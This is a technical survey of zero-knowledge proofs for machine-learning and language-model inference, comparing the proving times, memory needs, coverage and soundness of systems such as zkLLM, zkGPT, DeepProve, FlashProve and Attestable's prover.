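Halo2 arranges a computation in a grid of numbers, and the prover can fill this grid in many ways for the same model. To prove a ReLU on a 16-bit number, for example, the prover can break the number into bits, which takes 18 cells, or look up the answer, which takes two cells plus a table of 65,536 rows. The table requires more computation than the bits for a single ReLU, but less for a quarter of a million. The number of rows must be a power of two, so one row too many can nearly double the proving time.

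*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that makes these choices automatically. It simulates many possible grids for a model, estimates how long each would take on the available machine, and picks the fastest. It also uses Freivalds' check for matrix products. For VGG-16, the chosen grid took 637 seconds, compared with 1,474 for a fixed width of 40 columns. The choice of building blocks mattered even more. With only one way to build each operation, a small recommendation model took 860 seconds instead of 34.

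| Model | Weights | Operations per run | Processor threads | Memory of the machine | Prover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (thumbnails) | 0.28 million | 82 million | 32 | 256 GB | 53 s |
| Twitter's recommendation model | 48 million | 96 million | 32 | 256 GB | 359 s |
| VGG-16 (thumbnails) | 15 million | 628 million | 32 | 256 GB | 637 s |
| MobileNet v2 (ImageNet) | 3.5 million | 602 million | 64 | 512 GB | 1,226 s |
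| Image generator | 20 million | 22.9 billion | 128 | 1 TB | 3,601 s |
| Distilled GPT-2 | 81 million | 189 million | 128 | 1 TB | 3,652 s |

Progress is clearest on MobileNet, because Kang and colleagues had used the same family of models with the same proof system. The compiler's proof covered a larger MobileNet and took half the time on a machine half the size.

Chen and colleagues' results compare less favourably with zkCNN. Their proof for VGG-16 took 584 seconds, on hardware matched as closely as they could manage, while zkCNN's took 88. They claim the faster proof because their ResNet-18 took 53 seconds and was slightly more accurate than zkCNN's VGG-16, but ResNet-18 needs only about an eighth of the arithmetic that VGG-16 does. A company that just wants accurate labels can sensibly switch to a more efficient network, but a developer whose model is being evaluated has to produce the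 proof for that model.

The GPT-2 in the table is a distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate the original. Its proof took about an hour, and it was the largest model that Chen and colleagues could prove with 1 TB of memory. They do not state the length of the text. A pass over a single token requires about two operations per weight, and the 189 million operations are little more than that, so the proof probably covered one token with almost no text before it.

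The table also shows that the number of weights or operations is a poor predictor of proving time. The image generator needed about 120 times as many operations as GPT-2 but took slightly less time to prove on the same type of machine. Proving time grows with the size of the grid, which depends on the types of operations in the model and how efficiently the compiler can lay them out.

### Six proof systems on the same networks

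Most of these papers changed the network, the machine and the proof system all at once. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) tested six proof systems (Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN) on the same set of multi-layer perceptrons. These are the simplest kind of neural network, in which each layer is a matrix product followed by an activation function. Cao and colleagues, who worked at Modulus Labs, a company developing proofs for machine learning, measured how proving time and memory grew as the networks became larger and deeper. They compared the results with what commercial products would need, and used the gap to argue for a prover built specially for neural networks.

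This is a better way to compare proof systems than using times published in different papers. But perceptrons have no attention or softmax, which account for many of the lookups in a language model, so the ranking may not hold for transformers. The paper appeared in January 2023, but the Cryptology ePrint Archive lists it as a 2026 paper because the company posted it there in May 2026.

### The first proofs of an evaluation

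Liu and colleagues extended zkCNN to prove a classifier's accuracy on 20 images. South and colleagues later built a system for proving evaluations of almost any model, which they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration.

The ezkl software takes a model in a standard file format and compiles it into a Halo2 circuit, along with a large proving key and a verification key of a few kilobytes. In the "predict, then prove" routine, the developer first runs the model on the test set, then rounds the inputs and outputs to the precision of the circuit. Rounding can shift the outputs by a few per cent, so the developer should check that the score still holds before generating any proofs. The prover then builds one proof per input, or one per token for a language model, and the developer combines them into a score.

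South and colleagues tried this on eight kinds of model, from a linear regression to nanoGPT, a small transformer that they ran on a sample of programming problems. The original machine had a 10-core Intel Xeon processor, 1 TB of memory and no GPU. The final runs used similar cloud hardware that was about 20 per cent faster.

| Model | Weights | Constraints | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
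| Multi-layer perceptron (digits) | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 2,016,600 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 9,398,900 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

A constraint is an equation that the numbers in the circuit must satisfy, and the number of constraints grows with the number of operations in the model. According to South and colleagues, proving time is proportional to the number of constraints, rounded up to the next power of two. The number of weights is a poor predictor of proving time. The image decoder has four times as many weights as nanoGPT, but its proof took a twentieth of the time.

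The rule works well for the LSTM and the image decoder, which both took about 70 microseconds per constraint. nanoGPT took 296, about four times as long. Rounding up explains part of the difference, because nanoGPT's 9.4 million constraints become 16.8 million, while the image decoder's 2.02 million only become 2.1 million. After accounting for rounding, nanoGPT still took about two and a half times as long as the rule predicts. According to an appendix to the paper, growth is sublinear, meaning that doubling the model less than doubles the proving time, so splitting a model into chunks should reduce the total. But sublinear growth would make splitting increase the total. Splitting saves time only if proving time grows faster than the model, which the nanoGPT result suggests it does.

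The main limit was memory for the proving key. nanoGPT's key took up more than a fifth of the 1 TB available. If the key kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, a model of the same design with a little over a million weights would fill the machine's memory.

Comparing this result with Chen and colleagues' by model size alone would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two systems. They fitted a GPT-2 with 81 million weights, 325 times as many as nanoGPT, into the same amount of memory using the same underlying proof system. But the nanoGPT run took 51 million operations, or about 200 per weight, so it probably covered a hundred tokens or more, and the GPT-2 run took less than four times as many operations. The proving times were also close, at 2,781 and 3,652 seconds, although the GPT-2 prover had far more processor cores.

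Proving an evaluation was already practical for the smallest network. At 0.3 seconds each, proofs for all 10,000 images in the standard test set of handwritten digits would take 50 minutes. Proving nanoGPT's one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take 1,000 × 2,781 seconds, or about 32 days, if the proofs ran one after another. A thousand machines could finish in 46 minutes, but each would have to store the 219 GB key. If each answer were 500 tokens long and each token needed a separate proof, a single machine would take about 44 years.

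These figures are useful for planning within one proof system. A developer using ezkl can count a model's constraints in advance, which takes little computing, then estimate the time and memory for a test and check whether its machines are large enough. The figures don't predict what a different prover would need. Qu and colleagues later produced a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, which they describe as about 185 times faster than ZKML.

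Estimates for large modern models can be far too high when extrapolated from nanoGPT. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the FlashProve figures, uses 68,000 times as many weights per token as nanoGPT has in total. Multiplying nanoGPT's figures by 68,000 gives a proving key of 15 petabytes and a proving time of six years per proof, whereas FlashProve reportedly needs about nine seconds for a whole request.

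## Measurements on language models in research papers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have produced proofs for language models with billions of parameters. They highlight proving times, but a developer planning an evaluation also needs to know how many tokens each proof covers and which steps of the model it leaves out.

### Whole passes through models of up to 13 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on two families of open models from Meta, OPT and Llama 2, in sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The prover used 12 CPU cores and one Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU with 40 GB of memory. Proving took longest for the largest Llama 2 model tested, at 803 seconds. The verifier checked the 188 kB proof in about four seconds.

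Those 803 seconds cover a text of 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. The text came from C4, a collection of web pages, and was as long as OPT allows, so the model had no room to write an answer. An evaluation could run the same proof on a finished prompt and answer, but it would also have to prove the choice of each token in the answer.

The test used the lookup and softmax methods described above, with every weight and intermediate value scaled up by 65,536 and rounded. Multiplications inside the attention step raise the scale further, so a single table of exponentials would need about 2^80 rows. Sun and colleagues instead split each exponent into five digits with 65,536 possible values each. The lowest three digits are too small to change the result noticeably, so only the top two need exponentials. Rounding made the largest Llama 2 model slightly worse at predicting text, raising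 its perplexity from 6.520 to 6.528.

The prover used 23.1 GB of memory for this model. The model's 13 billion weights would take up 416 GB as 256-bit field elements, so the prover cannot have held them all in that form at once. Committing to the weights took another 16 minutes.

Sun and colleagues report that their prover is about 50 times faster than an earlier general-purpose prover. The earlier prover ran out of memory on models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, so for larger models they compared their times with estimates of how long it would have taken.

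By a rough calculation, the proof still took about 2,400 times as long as the pass itself. Running 2,048 tokens through 13 billion weights takes about 53 trillion operations. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and at half that speed it would finish the pass in about a third of a second.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports an independent rerun of zkLLM that took 388.3 seconds, the figure quoted in the first section. The rerun used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Sun and colleagues had needed 620 seconds for the same model on the A100. The difference may come from newer code or from a shorter text, but the paper does not state the length of the text in the rerun. The paper's own, lighter protocol worked on tables with 64 rows, and a row normally stands for one token.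 If the rerun also covered 64 tokens, the proof took 6.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.19 seconds if it covered 2,048.

The rerun's proof size of 183 kB comes from Sun and colleagues' paper and is not an independent measurement. Its verification time of 2.36 seconds probably comes from there too, because it matches theirs to the last digit even though the processor was different.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reused zkLLM's GPU code for field and curve arithmetic, and its design comes closer to an evaluation. The auditor first chooses how to score the model and which range of scores is acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The default score is the loss, which measures how improbable each actual next token in a text is under the model. Computing the loss doesn't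 require the model to generate anything, so the developer doesn't have to prove that it selected tokens by a given rule. The auditor can also use the probability that the model gives to the correct label as the score, which would suit a multiple-choice test.

For a 512-token text on a 40 GB A100, proving took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters took between 41.0 and 58.8 seconds, and softmax accounted for 56 to 64 per cent of that time. All the products with weight matrices together took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds. This fits the theory that matrix products take much less computation to prove than attention scores.

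None of these times comes from a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately on synthetic numbers in tables of the right shape, then added up the times, counting each one as often as the model uses that operation. They measured the weight-matrix products directly but estimated some of the other times from measurements at different sizes.

They also report commitment times separately, but only for the weights. Neither the proving time nor the commitment time seems to include commitments to intermediate values, which could take substantial work. The OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters produces about 200 million attention scores for a 512-token text. If the prover committed to those scores as fast as it commits to weights, committing to them once would take about 27 seconds, in addition to the proving time of 58.8 seconds.

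Sun and colleagues also proved this OPT model on a 40 GB A100, which allows a comparison across two years. They needed 221 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or 9.3 tokens per second, while Liang and colleagues proved 8.7 tokens per second on a shorter text. The shorter text should have given the newer prover an advantage, since tokens have fewer earlier tokens to attend to. A text of 2,048 tokens would have 16 times as many attention scores, and if softmax time grew in proportion, softmax alone would take the newer prover almost nine minutes. The two papers may not count exactly the same steps, but the comparison gives no evidence that GPU provers became faster between 2024 and 2026.

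### GPT-2 and what counts as a token

Qu and colleagues wanted to prove GPT-2 inference in under a minute on an ordinary server without a GPU. Their prover, zkGPT, took 21.8 seconds for a 32-token text, or about 1.5 tokens per second, and produced a 101 kB proof.

Much of zkGPT's speed comes from the matrix and rounding steps described in the theory section, which take less computation. Another part comes from a technique called "circuit squeeze". A sum-check prover normally works backwards through a circuit one layer at a time, and its threads have to wait for each other at every layer. A language model makes a very deep circuit, so the threads spend much of their time waiting. The zkGPT prover supplies all the rounded results in advance as part of its secret input. It can then check the rounding in the model's first and last layers at the same time, because neither check depends on the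 other. This makes the circuit shallow and wide, which keeps all the threads busy. The prover also handles several matrix products in one run of the protocol.

Qu and colleagues also compared zkGPT with two interactive systems. It was 279 times faster than one from 2024 and 5.1 times faster than a more recent one, whose proofs were 23,000 times larger than zkGPT's, at about 2.3 GB each. The code Qu and colleagues released supports only GPT-2, and they recommend a server with at least 200 GB of memory. That is about a hundred times the memory zkLLM used for the smallest OPT model, which is roughly the same size as GPT-2.

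Gailly and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Lagrange Labs, report much higher rates for DeepProve, which proves GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, at about 86. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. When they spread the work over several machines, the rate rose to 1,855 tokens per minute. The single-machine rates are a better guide to the cost of an evaluation, because extra machines don't reduce the total computation.

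In the documentation for their public code, Gailly and colleagues give rates roughly a third of those in the paper's abstract. On a server with 24 processor cores and 504 GB of memory, a 512-token text took 7.6 minutes for GPT-2 (67 tokens per minute) and 19 minutes for Gemma 3 (27 tokens per minute). A stronger machine or a different text length could explain the gap. Until someone reproduces the higher rates, the lower ones are safer for planning.

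Gemma 3 comes in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the size tested is missing from both sets of headline figures. The Gemma 3 proof took only two and a half times as long as the GPT-2 proof, so the model was probably one of the smallest. Lagrange Labs says that the open-source release includes reproducible benchmarks and that support for Llama-type models is still in development.

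Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as the first system to efficiently prove a full answer, including all its generated tokens. They call zkGPT a "proof-of-concept partial implementation for a single token" and write that zkLLM handles only specific components such as softmax.

Sun and colleagues claim that zkLLM proves the entire inference process, and their method covers matrix products and activation functions as well as softmax. They timed attention on its own only in an additional experiment. The criticism of zkLLM is therefore hard to reconcile with the paper, although their test does not include generated text.

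The criticism of zkGPT is partly right. Qu and colleagues define the model's input as a table of numbers with one row per token, and their definition of the computation ends at the last transformer layer. This leaves out the conversion of tokens into numbers at the start, and the calculation of next-token probabilities and the choice of a token at the end. But the table has a row for every position in the text, so the proof covers 32 positions instead of one.

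This difference in counting explains most of the 20- to 60-fold speed-up over the state of the art that Gailly and colleagues claim. Their documentation lists zkGPT at about 0.05 tokens per second, the rate one gets by counting a 21.8-second proof as a single token. For DeepProve, they count all 512 tokens in the text. Counting zkGPT's 32 tokens the same way gives 1.5 tokens per second. DeepProve's rate is 1.1 in the documentation and 2.9 in the abstract.

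That comparison somewhat understates DeepProve's performance. By Qu and colleagues' formula for GPT-2, the attention step needs about four times as many rounding checks per token at 512 tokens as at 32. DeepProve also covers steps that zkGPT leaves out. DeepProve's prover may well be a few times faster for the same work, but most of the claimed gain comes from proving a finished text in one pass, and an evaluation would also get that speedup.

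### Separate pieces of larger models

DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, is the largest model in these papers. Wang converted it to integer arithmetic, named the result ZK-DeepSeek, and calls it fully verifiable. But Wang timed only eight components, each separately and on a table with 24 rows, and did not time a complete layer or a complete pass.

The tests ran on a workstation with an Intel i9 processor, 64 GB of memory, and 800 GB of disk space used as extra memory. The prover didn't use the machine's GPU. Proving that the model chose the right experts for each token took 41 minutes, and proving one softmax step took 11 hours. The slowest component to prove was a product with a single weight matrix, at 204,138 seconds, or 2.4 days.

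That matrix has 3.7 million weights, about one in 180,000 of the model's total. About 95 per cent of the time went into proofs about the weights alone, which Wang's method can reuse for later inputs with the precautions described in the theory section. A second input would then take about 2.6 hours for this matrix. At the same speed, the weight proofs for the whole model would take this workstation about 1,100 years, which is impractical even if they are done only once.

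Wang's prover is slow partly because it proves small segments and then merges the proofs. The fastest segment proof takes more than two seconds, and the softmax step alone needs 3,072 segment proofs before any merging. The prover was also written with a JavaScript library for ordinary processors. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster, but that would still be far slower than zkLLM. Liang and colleagues' softmax proof handles about 200 million attention scores in well under a minute on a GPU, while Wang's took 11 hours for 74,000.

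Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, also divide a model into pieces. They built a separate proof protocol for each basic operation, so that a developer can combine the protocols for a new architecture without designing a prover from scratch. They tested single operations, complete passes and larger models. They report smaller proofs, faster verification and better numerical accuracy, and say that OpenLLM outperforms earlier systems on complete passes but is only competitive in speed with interactive protocols. Their abstract gives no timings to compare with the others.

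*NanoZK* takes the division further by proving each layer separately, which also makes it possible to prove only some of them.

### The measurements side by side

The table includes only results with a stated proving time. Tokens per second means all the tokens in the text divided by the proving time. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others. "Available" means the machine's memory rather than the amount the prover used.

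| Source | Model and parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Memory | Tokens per second | Left unproved | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | OPT, 125 million | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 73.9 s | 1.9 GB | 27.7* | choice of tokens | yes |
| Sun and colleagues | OPT, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 221 s | 3.7 GB | 9.3* | choice of tokens | yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 620 s | 15.5 GB | 3.3* | choice of tokens | yes |
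| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s | 23.1 GB | 2.6* | choice of tokens | yes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (zkLLM rerun) | Llama 2, 7 billion | not stated | RTX 3090 GPU | 388.3 s | 32 GB main memory available | unknown | choice of tokens | yes |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | 32 | CPU server | 21.8 s | at least 200 GB recommended | 1.5* | first and last steps, choice of tokens | yes |
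| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2, probably 124 million | 512 | 24-core CPU server | 7.6 min | 504 GB available | 1.1 | nothing, by their account | yes |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3, size not stated | 512 | 24-core CPU server | 19 min | 504 GB available | 0.45 | nothing, by their account | yes |
| Liang and colleagues | smallest model, 125 million | 512 | A100 GPU | 15.7 s (sum of parts) | 40 GB on GPU available | 32.6* | no complete proof timed | promised |
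| Liang and colleagues | OPT, 1.3 billion | 512 | A100 GPU | 58.8 s (sum of parts) | 40 GB on GPU available | 8.7* | no complete proof timed | promised |
| Liang and colleagues | largest model, 13 billion | 512 | A100 GPU | 130.6 s (sum of parts) | 40 GB on GPU available | 3.9* | no complete proof timed | promised |
| Wang | one matrix of DeepSeek-V3, 3.7 million of 671 billion* | 24 | desktop CPU | 204,138 s | 64 GB, plus 800 GB of disk | not applicable | the rest of the model | yes |

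The table does not show steady progress. The clearest gain is from Chen and colleagues' ZKML to zkGPT, which is 185 times as fast and uses a prover built on the sum-check protocol instead of a general-purpose one. Among sum-check provers, the rates per token have changed little. DeepProve's rate is between about half and twice zkGPT's, and the calculated rate for zkLLMPoT is close to what zkLLM achieved two years earlier. Coverage has improved, because DeepProve can prove a complete answer. Companies claim much higher speeds. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the firm Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on a single GPU.

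The evidence on model size is better, since two papers each tested many sizes with one prover on one type of GPU. The largest OPT model they tested has 104 times as many parameters as the smallest, but proving time increased only 9.6-fold in Sun and colleagues' tests and 8.3-fold in Liang and colleagues' tests. Both increases are close to the square root of 104.

One reason is that the number of attention scores depends on the length of the text and the number of heads and layers, which grow more slowly than the number of weights or not at all. Liang and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 heads, took 42.4 seconds to prove, while the slightly smaller OPT model, with 32 heads, took 58.8 seconds. Another reason, according to Sun and colleagues, is that larger tables make better use of the GPU.

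The square-root pattern probably won't continue up to frontier sizes. Once the weight matrices are wider than the text is long, the work of proving products with them grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. This work took about a tenth of the proving time for Liang and colleagues' models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it could take a third at 13 billion. For a dense model with hundreds of billions of parameters, it would take most of the proving time, which would then grow almost as fast as the model.

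Sun and colleagues timed proofs of one attention step on texts of 128 to 4,096 tokens and found that proving time depended heavily on text length and little on model size. Using a rate measured at 32 or 512 tokens therefore underestimates the proving time for a long answer from the same model.

Differences in hardware make it impossible to rank the provers from this table. zkLLM produced a proof for the smallest OPT model about 25 times faster than DeepProve did for GPT-2, although the models are of similar size and zkLLM's text was four times as long. But zkLLM ran on a GPU and DeepProve on a CPU, and GPUs can speed up proving by more than that. Even on the same GPU, Liang and colleagues saw the same test take up to 70 times as long when other users shared the machine.

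zkGPT and DeepProve would be the easiest pair to compare fairly. Both have public code, run on ordinary processors and support GPT-2, so one server and one text would be enough. zkLLM's published results have no model in common with either.

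## Speeds reported without a test that others can run

The Israeli start-up Attestable reported some of the highest speeds of 2026 without publishing its code, so nobody else can check them, whereas anyone with a suitable server can check those of zkGPT and DeepProve. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, and Globes reported in February 2026 that investors had valued it at $71 million before it had a product. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company wrote at its launch in August that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible, but "We solved it". Chief executive Yogev Bar-On also speaks of a breakthrough in Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, but he doesn't explain the mathematics.

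### Attestable's figures

Attestable tested its prover on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, using one H100. The company's technical post, as quoted by noze, gives speeds of 53 tokens per second for a single 16,000-token text and 77 for a batch of four 4,000-token texts. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and an ordinary processor checks them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. FlashProve's proofs are more than twice as large and take much longer to check, although each covers only 1,024 tokens.

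The post gives no proving times, but they follow from the speeds if Attestable counts every token in the text. The long text would then have taken about 309 seconds, and the four shorter ones about 213 seconds in total.

noze also lists what Attestable left out:

- the name of the proof system
- the size of the field, the number of random checks and any analysis of soundness
- the memory that the prover needs
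- code, or any other means of repeating the test.

Attestable reports 100 bits of security, meaning a cheater would need about 2^100 attempts to get a false proof accepted. Outsiders can't verify this without knowing which finite field the proof system uses and how many checks it makes.

The company discloses some limits. It labels the speeds "alpha results", accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and converts the numbers in matrix products to integers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the company had not released its code by November 2026, when Anthropic cited the speeds in its technical report on FlashProve.

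### Could one GPU do this?

Readers can calculate whether an H100 is fast enough for the claim to be possible. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 billion operations per token, at about two operations per weight. At 53 tokens per second, that is 3.3 trillion operations per second, plus about a tenth more for attention.

The slower, PCIe version of the H100 can perform 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to the Nvidia white paper cited in *Beyond Capacity* (2026), and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The model's own arithmetic would therefore use about 0.2 per cent of the GPU's 8-bit peak. That leaves a lot of spare capacity for the prover, but it can't use all of it because the circuits behind the peak figure only multiply small numbers.

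Ordinary serving of the same model is much faster than Attestable's prover. In a post on Google's page for the model, the hosting company HexGrid Cloud reports 1,168 tokens per second on one RTX 6000 PRO, a different Nvidia GPU, with 548 of them generated and the rest from prompts. The total is 22 times Attestable's speed, but the card was not fully loaded, so the true overhead ratio is probably higher.

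FlashProve's baseline is better. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, FlashProve's overhead ratio compares proving with prompt processing, in which the model reads a whole text at once. If Gemma 4 31B used an H100 equally well, it would read about 4,300 tokens per second. Attestable's overhead ratio would then be about 80, within FlashProve's range of 72 to 94.

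The single GPU is also believable, although its memory limits how the prover can store the weights. vLLM's *gemma 4 31B it* recommends two H100s for running the model with 16-bit weights, which take up 62 GB of one card's 80 GB and leave little room for anything else. The weights would take up 31 GB as 8-bit integers but 124 GB as 4-byte field elements, so the prover has to convert them in portions or keep some of them outside the GPU. Attestable may need about as much main memory as FlashProve (290 GB), which would matter to a developer who wants to run hundreds of provers at once.

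Attestable claims a speed slightly below that of FlashProve, whose code is public. FlashProve handles about 3.7 trillion model operations per second on an H100. The claimed rate is about 50 times that of the zkLLM paper, whose proof for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 handled about 66 billion operations per second on an A100. Jumps of this size do happen in the field. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model that FlashProve was tested on, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf.

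*Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different way of checking a model's answers, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. At FlashProve's given speed of 110 tokens per second, the whole request should take about nine seconds. The number of answer tokens checked can't explain the gap, because Ticong reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. More likely, that speed is an average over many requests proved together, which share the work of loading the weights. An evaluation also has many requests, so the average is still the right figure for its total cost.

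Attestable's two speeds also make it possible to check how much proving time attention takes. Both tests cover about 16,400 tokens, so the work on weight matrices should be nearly the same, and most of the extra 96 seconds for the long text must come from attention scores. The model card *Gemma-4-31B-IT* lists ten layers, each with 32 heads, that compare every token with all earlier ones. The other 50 layers compare each token only with those a limited distance back. In the ten full layers, the long text produces about 43 billion scores and the four short texts about 11 billion. The prover must have handled the additional 32 billion at about 335 million per second.

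That is about 60 times the rate in Liang and colleagues' softmax measurements on an A100. FlashProve's rate is much closer. Llama 4 Maverick has 48 layers with 40 heads each, so a 1,024-token text produces about a billion scores. At FlashProve's speed, that is 108 million scores per second. FlashProve also does all its other work in that time, so a rate three times higher for the scores alone is believable.

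Checks like these can expose claims that break a physical limit. For Gemma 4 31B, a speed above about 24,000 tokens per second would exceed the H100's peak even without the work of proving. The checks can also expose figures that contradict each other. noze noticed that Cao and colleagues described an overhead of roughly 1,000 times, but their timings of 0.008 seconds to run a small network and 0.6 seconds to prove it give an overhead of 75 times.

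Attestable's figures pass both arithmetic tests, so the speeds are possible, but they may not have been measured. The tests also can't show whether the proof covers every step of the model, keeps the weights secret or would prevent cheating.

### Two slower claims

In a 2025 preprint, Xie, Lu and colleagues present zkPyTorch, which compiles ordinary model code into a form that a prover can handle. They report 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, both on one processor core. noze points out that the preprint describes no experimental set-up.

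The two timings are at least consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues counted 628 million operations for VGG-16, so the prover handled about 285 million per second. For Llama 3 it handled about 107 million per second. A lower rate is expected for a language model, which needs more lookups for softmax and similar steps.

Polyhedra, the company behind zkPyTorch, has also published speeds for its sum-check software. One processor thread handled 134 million multiplications and additions in 15.08 seconds, according to The Block's *Polyhedra Sets Sights on Ethereum Roadmap & ZKML after Unlocking Massive ZK*. At that speed, it would handle 1.3 billion in 150 seconds, but Llama 3 needs about 8 billion multiplications per token. The 150-second claim is possible only if the prover uses a shortcut for matrix products, such as Thaler's, instead of processing each multiplication separately.

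The 150-second figure is less clearly defined. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes proving several tokens in one batch to avoid repeated work. If the figure is an average over a batch, proving a single token on its own would take longer. If every token takes 150 seconds, a 1,000-token answer would occupy one core for more than 41 hours.

The other claim comes from a talk at the May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes. The speaker reported that proving took 1.5 seconds per token for GPT-2, compared with 3,600 seconds three years earlier, and reported a tenfold improvement on the state of the art. The prover combines different kinds of matrix operation into a single constraint. It also uses the regular structure of tables of exponentials to make proving time grow more slowly than the table. Batching and parallel computation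 provide further savings.

All of this is plausible. GPT-2 needs about 250 million operations per token, so the claimed rate is about 165 million operations per second, not much more than zkPyTorch's on one core. But the speaker's summary gives neither the hardware nor the length of the text, and the claim depends on what counts as a token. zkGPT took 21.8 seconds for a pass over 32 tokens, or 0.68 seconds per token. The new prover is about 15 times as fast as zkGPT if it needs 1.5 seconds for a whole pass of that length, but less than half as fast if it needs 1.5 seconds for each position.

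### Why speed is weak evidence without a soundness analysis

A speed test runs an honest prover on a true statement, so a broken proof system passes it as easily as a sound one. The flaw may even be the reason the system is fast.

Suppose each random check has a one in two chance of catching a false proof. The false proof then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of passing 100 independent checks. With only 30 checks, the proof is smaller and faster to verify, but the chance rises to about one in a billion. That chance would be low enough if the verifier chose the checks itself, because a cheating prover would have only one attempt. In a non-interactive proof, a hash of the prover's messages determines the checks, so the prover can change a message slightly and try again in private, without limit. A GPU can calculate a billion hashes in about a second.

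Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed this use of a hash in 1986, and cryptographers call it the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Most security proofs for it assume that the hash behaves like a random function. No real hash does, and Goldwasser and Kalai showed in 2003 that the transformation can fail for that reason. Most designers didn't worry, because Goldwasser and Kalai had built their example protocol to fail.

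Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, then broke a standard protocol, already in practical use, that applies the sum-check protocol layer by layer. Their attack uses a program that calculates the proof system's own hash as one of its steps. This lets the program compute the random point at which the verifier will check the result and make a false polynomial agree with the true one there, so the false proof passes.

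The attack can be adapted to any hash function. An attacker can also take any program and any false output, and write a second program that gives the same results as the first when run, but for which a proof of the false output passes verification. Testing the second program on examples would not reveal the trick.

Designers can block this attack by choosing a hash that is too complex for the proved program to compute, or by restricting which programs the system accepts. Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed a modified version of the transformation that should resist such attacks.

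A public architecture gives an AI evaluation some protection, because a transformer doesn't need to calculate a hash and inspectors could look for one. The protection is weaker in designs like that of Kang and colleagues, where the proof includes a hash of the weights for a legitimate reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the attack applies to Attestable's prover, because they don't know which proof system it uses.

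*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, reports that its system passed all 14 of its cheating tests. Those tests cover only 14 tricks, and the 2025 attack used one that nobody had thought to test. The preprint's fastest result for a large model is a proof in 1.49 seconds for part of a calculation in a model with 30 billion parameters. That result relies on public weights, so it is weak evidence of the cost of proving a secret model.

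FlashProve's developers also proved soundness in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof covers a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier has matched the reference verifier's results on every test, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system.

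Machine checking can find errors that human readers miss. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, checked 30 pages of its own mathematics by machine and found that one protocol had a weaker secrecy guarantee than the company had claimed.

Attestable could let others examine its soundness without releasing its prover. Only the verifier's checks determine whether a false proof passes, so cryptographers could start looking for flaws with a full description of the protocol and the verifier's code. Outsiders could then test the speed by sending new prompts and timing the proofs, although they would have to trust the company's count of the GPUs it used.

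## What the measured proofs leave out of a frontier evaluation

Most of the timings so far are for proving that an integer version of a model produced given predictions from a given text. In a test of a frontier model, by contrast, the developer normally runs the model in floating-point arithmetic on many chips, picks tokens at random, may let the model use other programs, and needs a grader to turn the answers into a score. Better engineering could close most of these gaps, but a few would remain however fast provers became, because they concern facts that no calculation can establish.

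### The integer version of the model

Researchers usually measure the damage from quantisation by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

| Source | Model | Text collection | Perplexity, floating point | Perplexity, integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | OPT, 125 million | C4 | 26.56 | 26.65 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | C4 | 7.036 | 7.049 |
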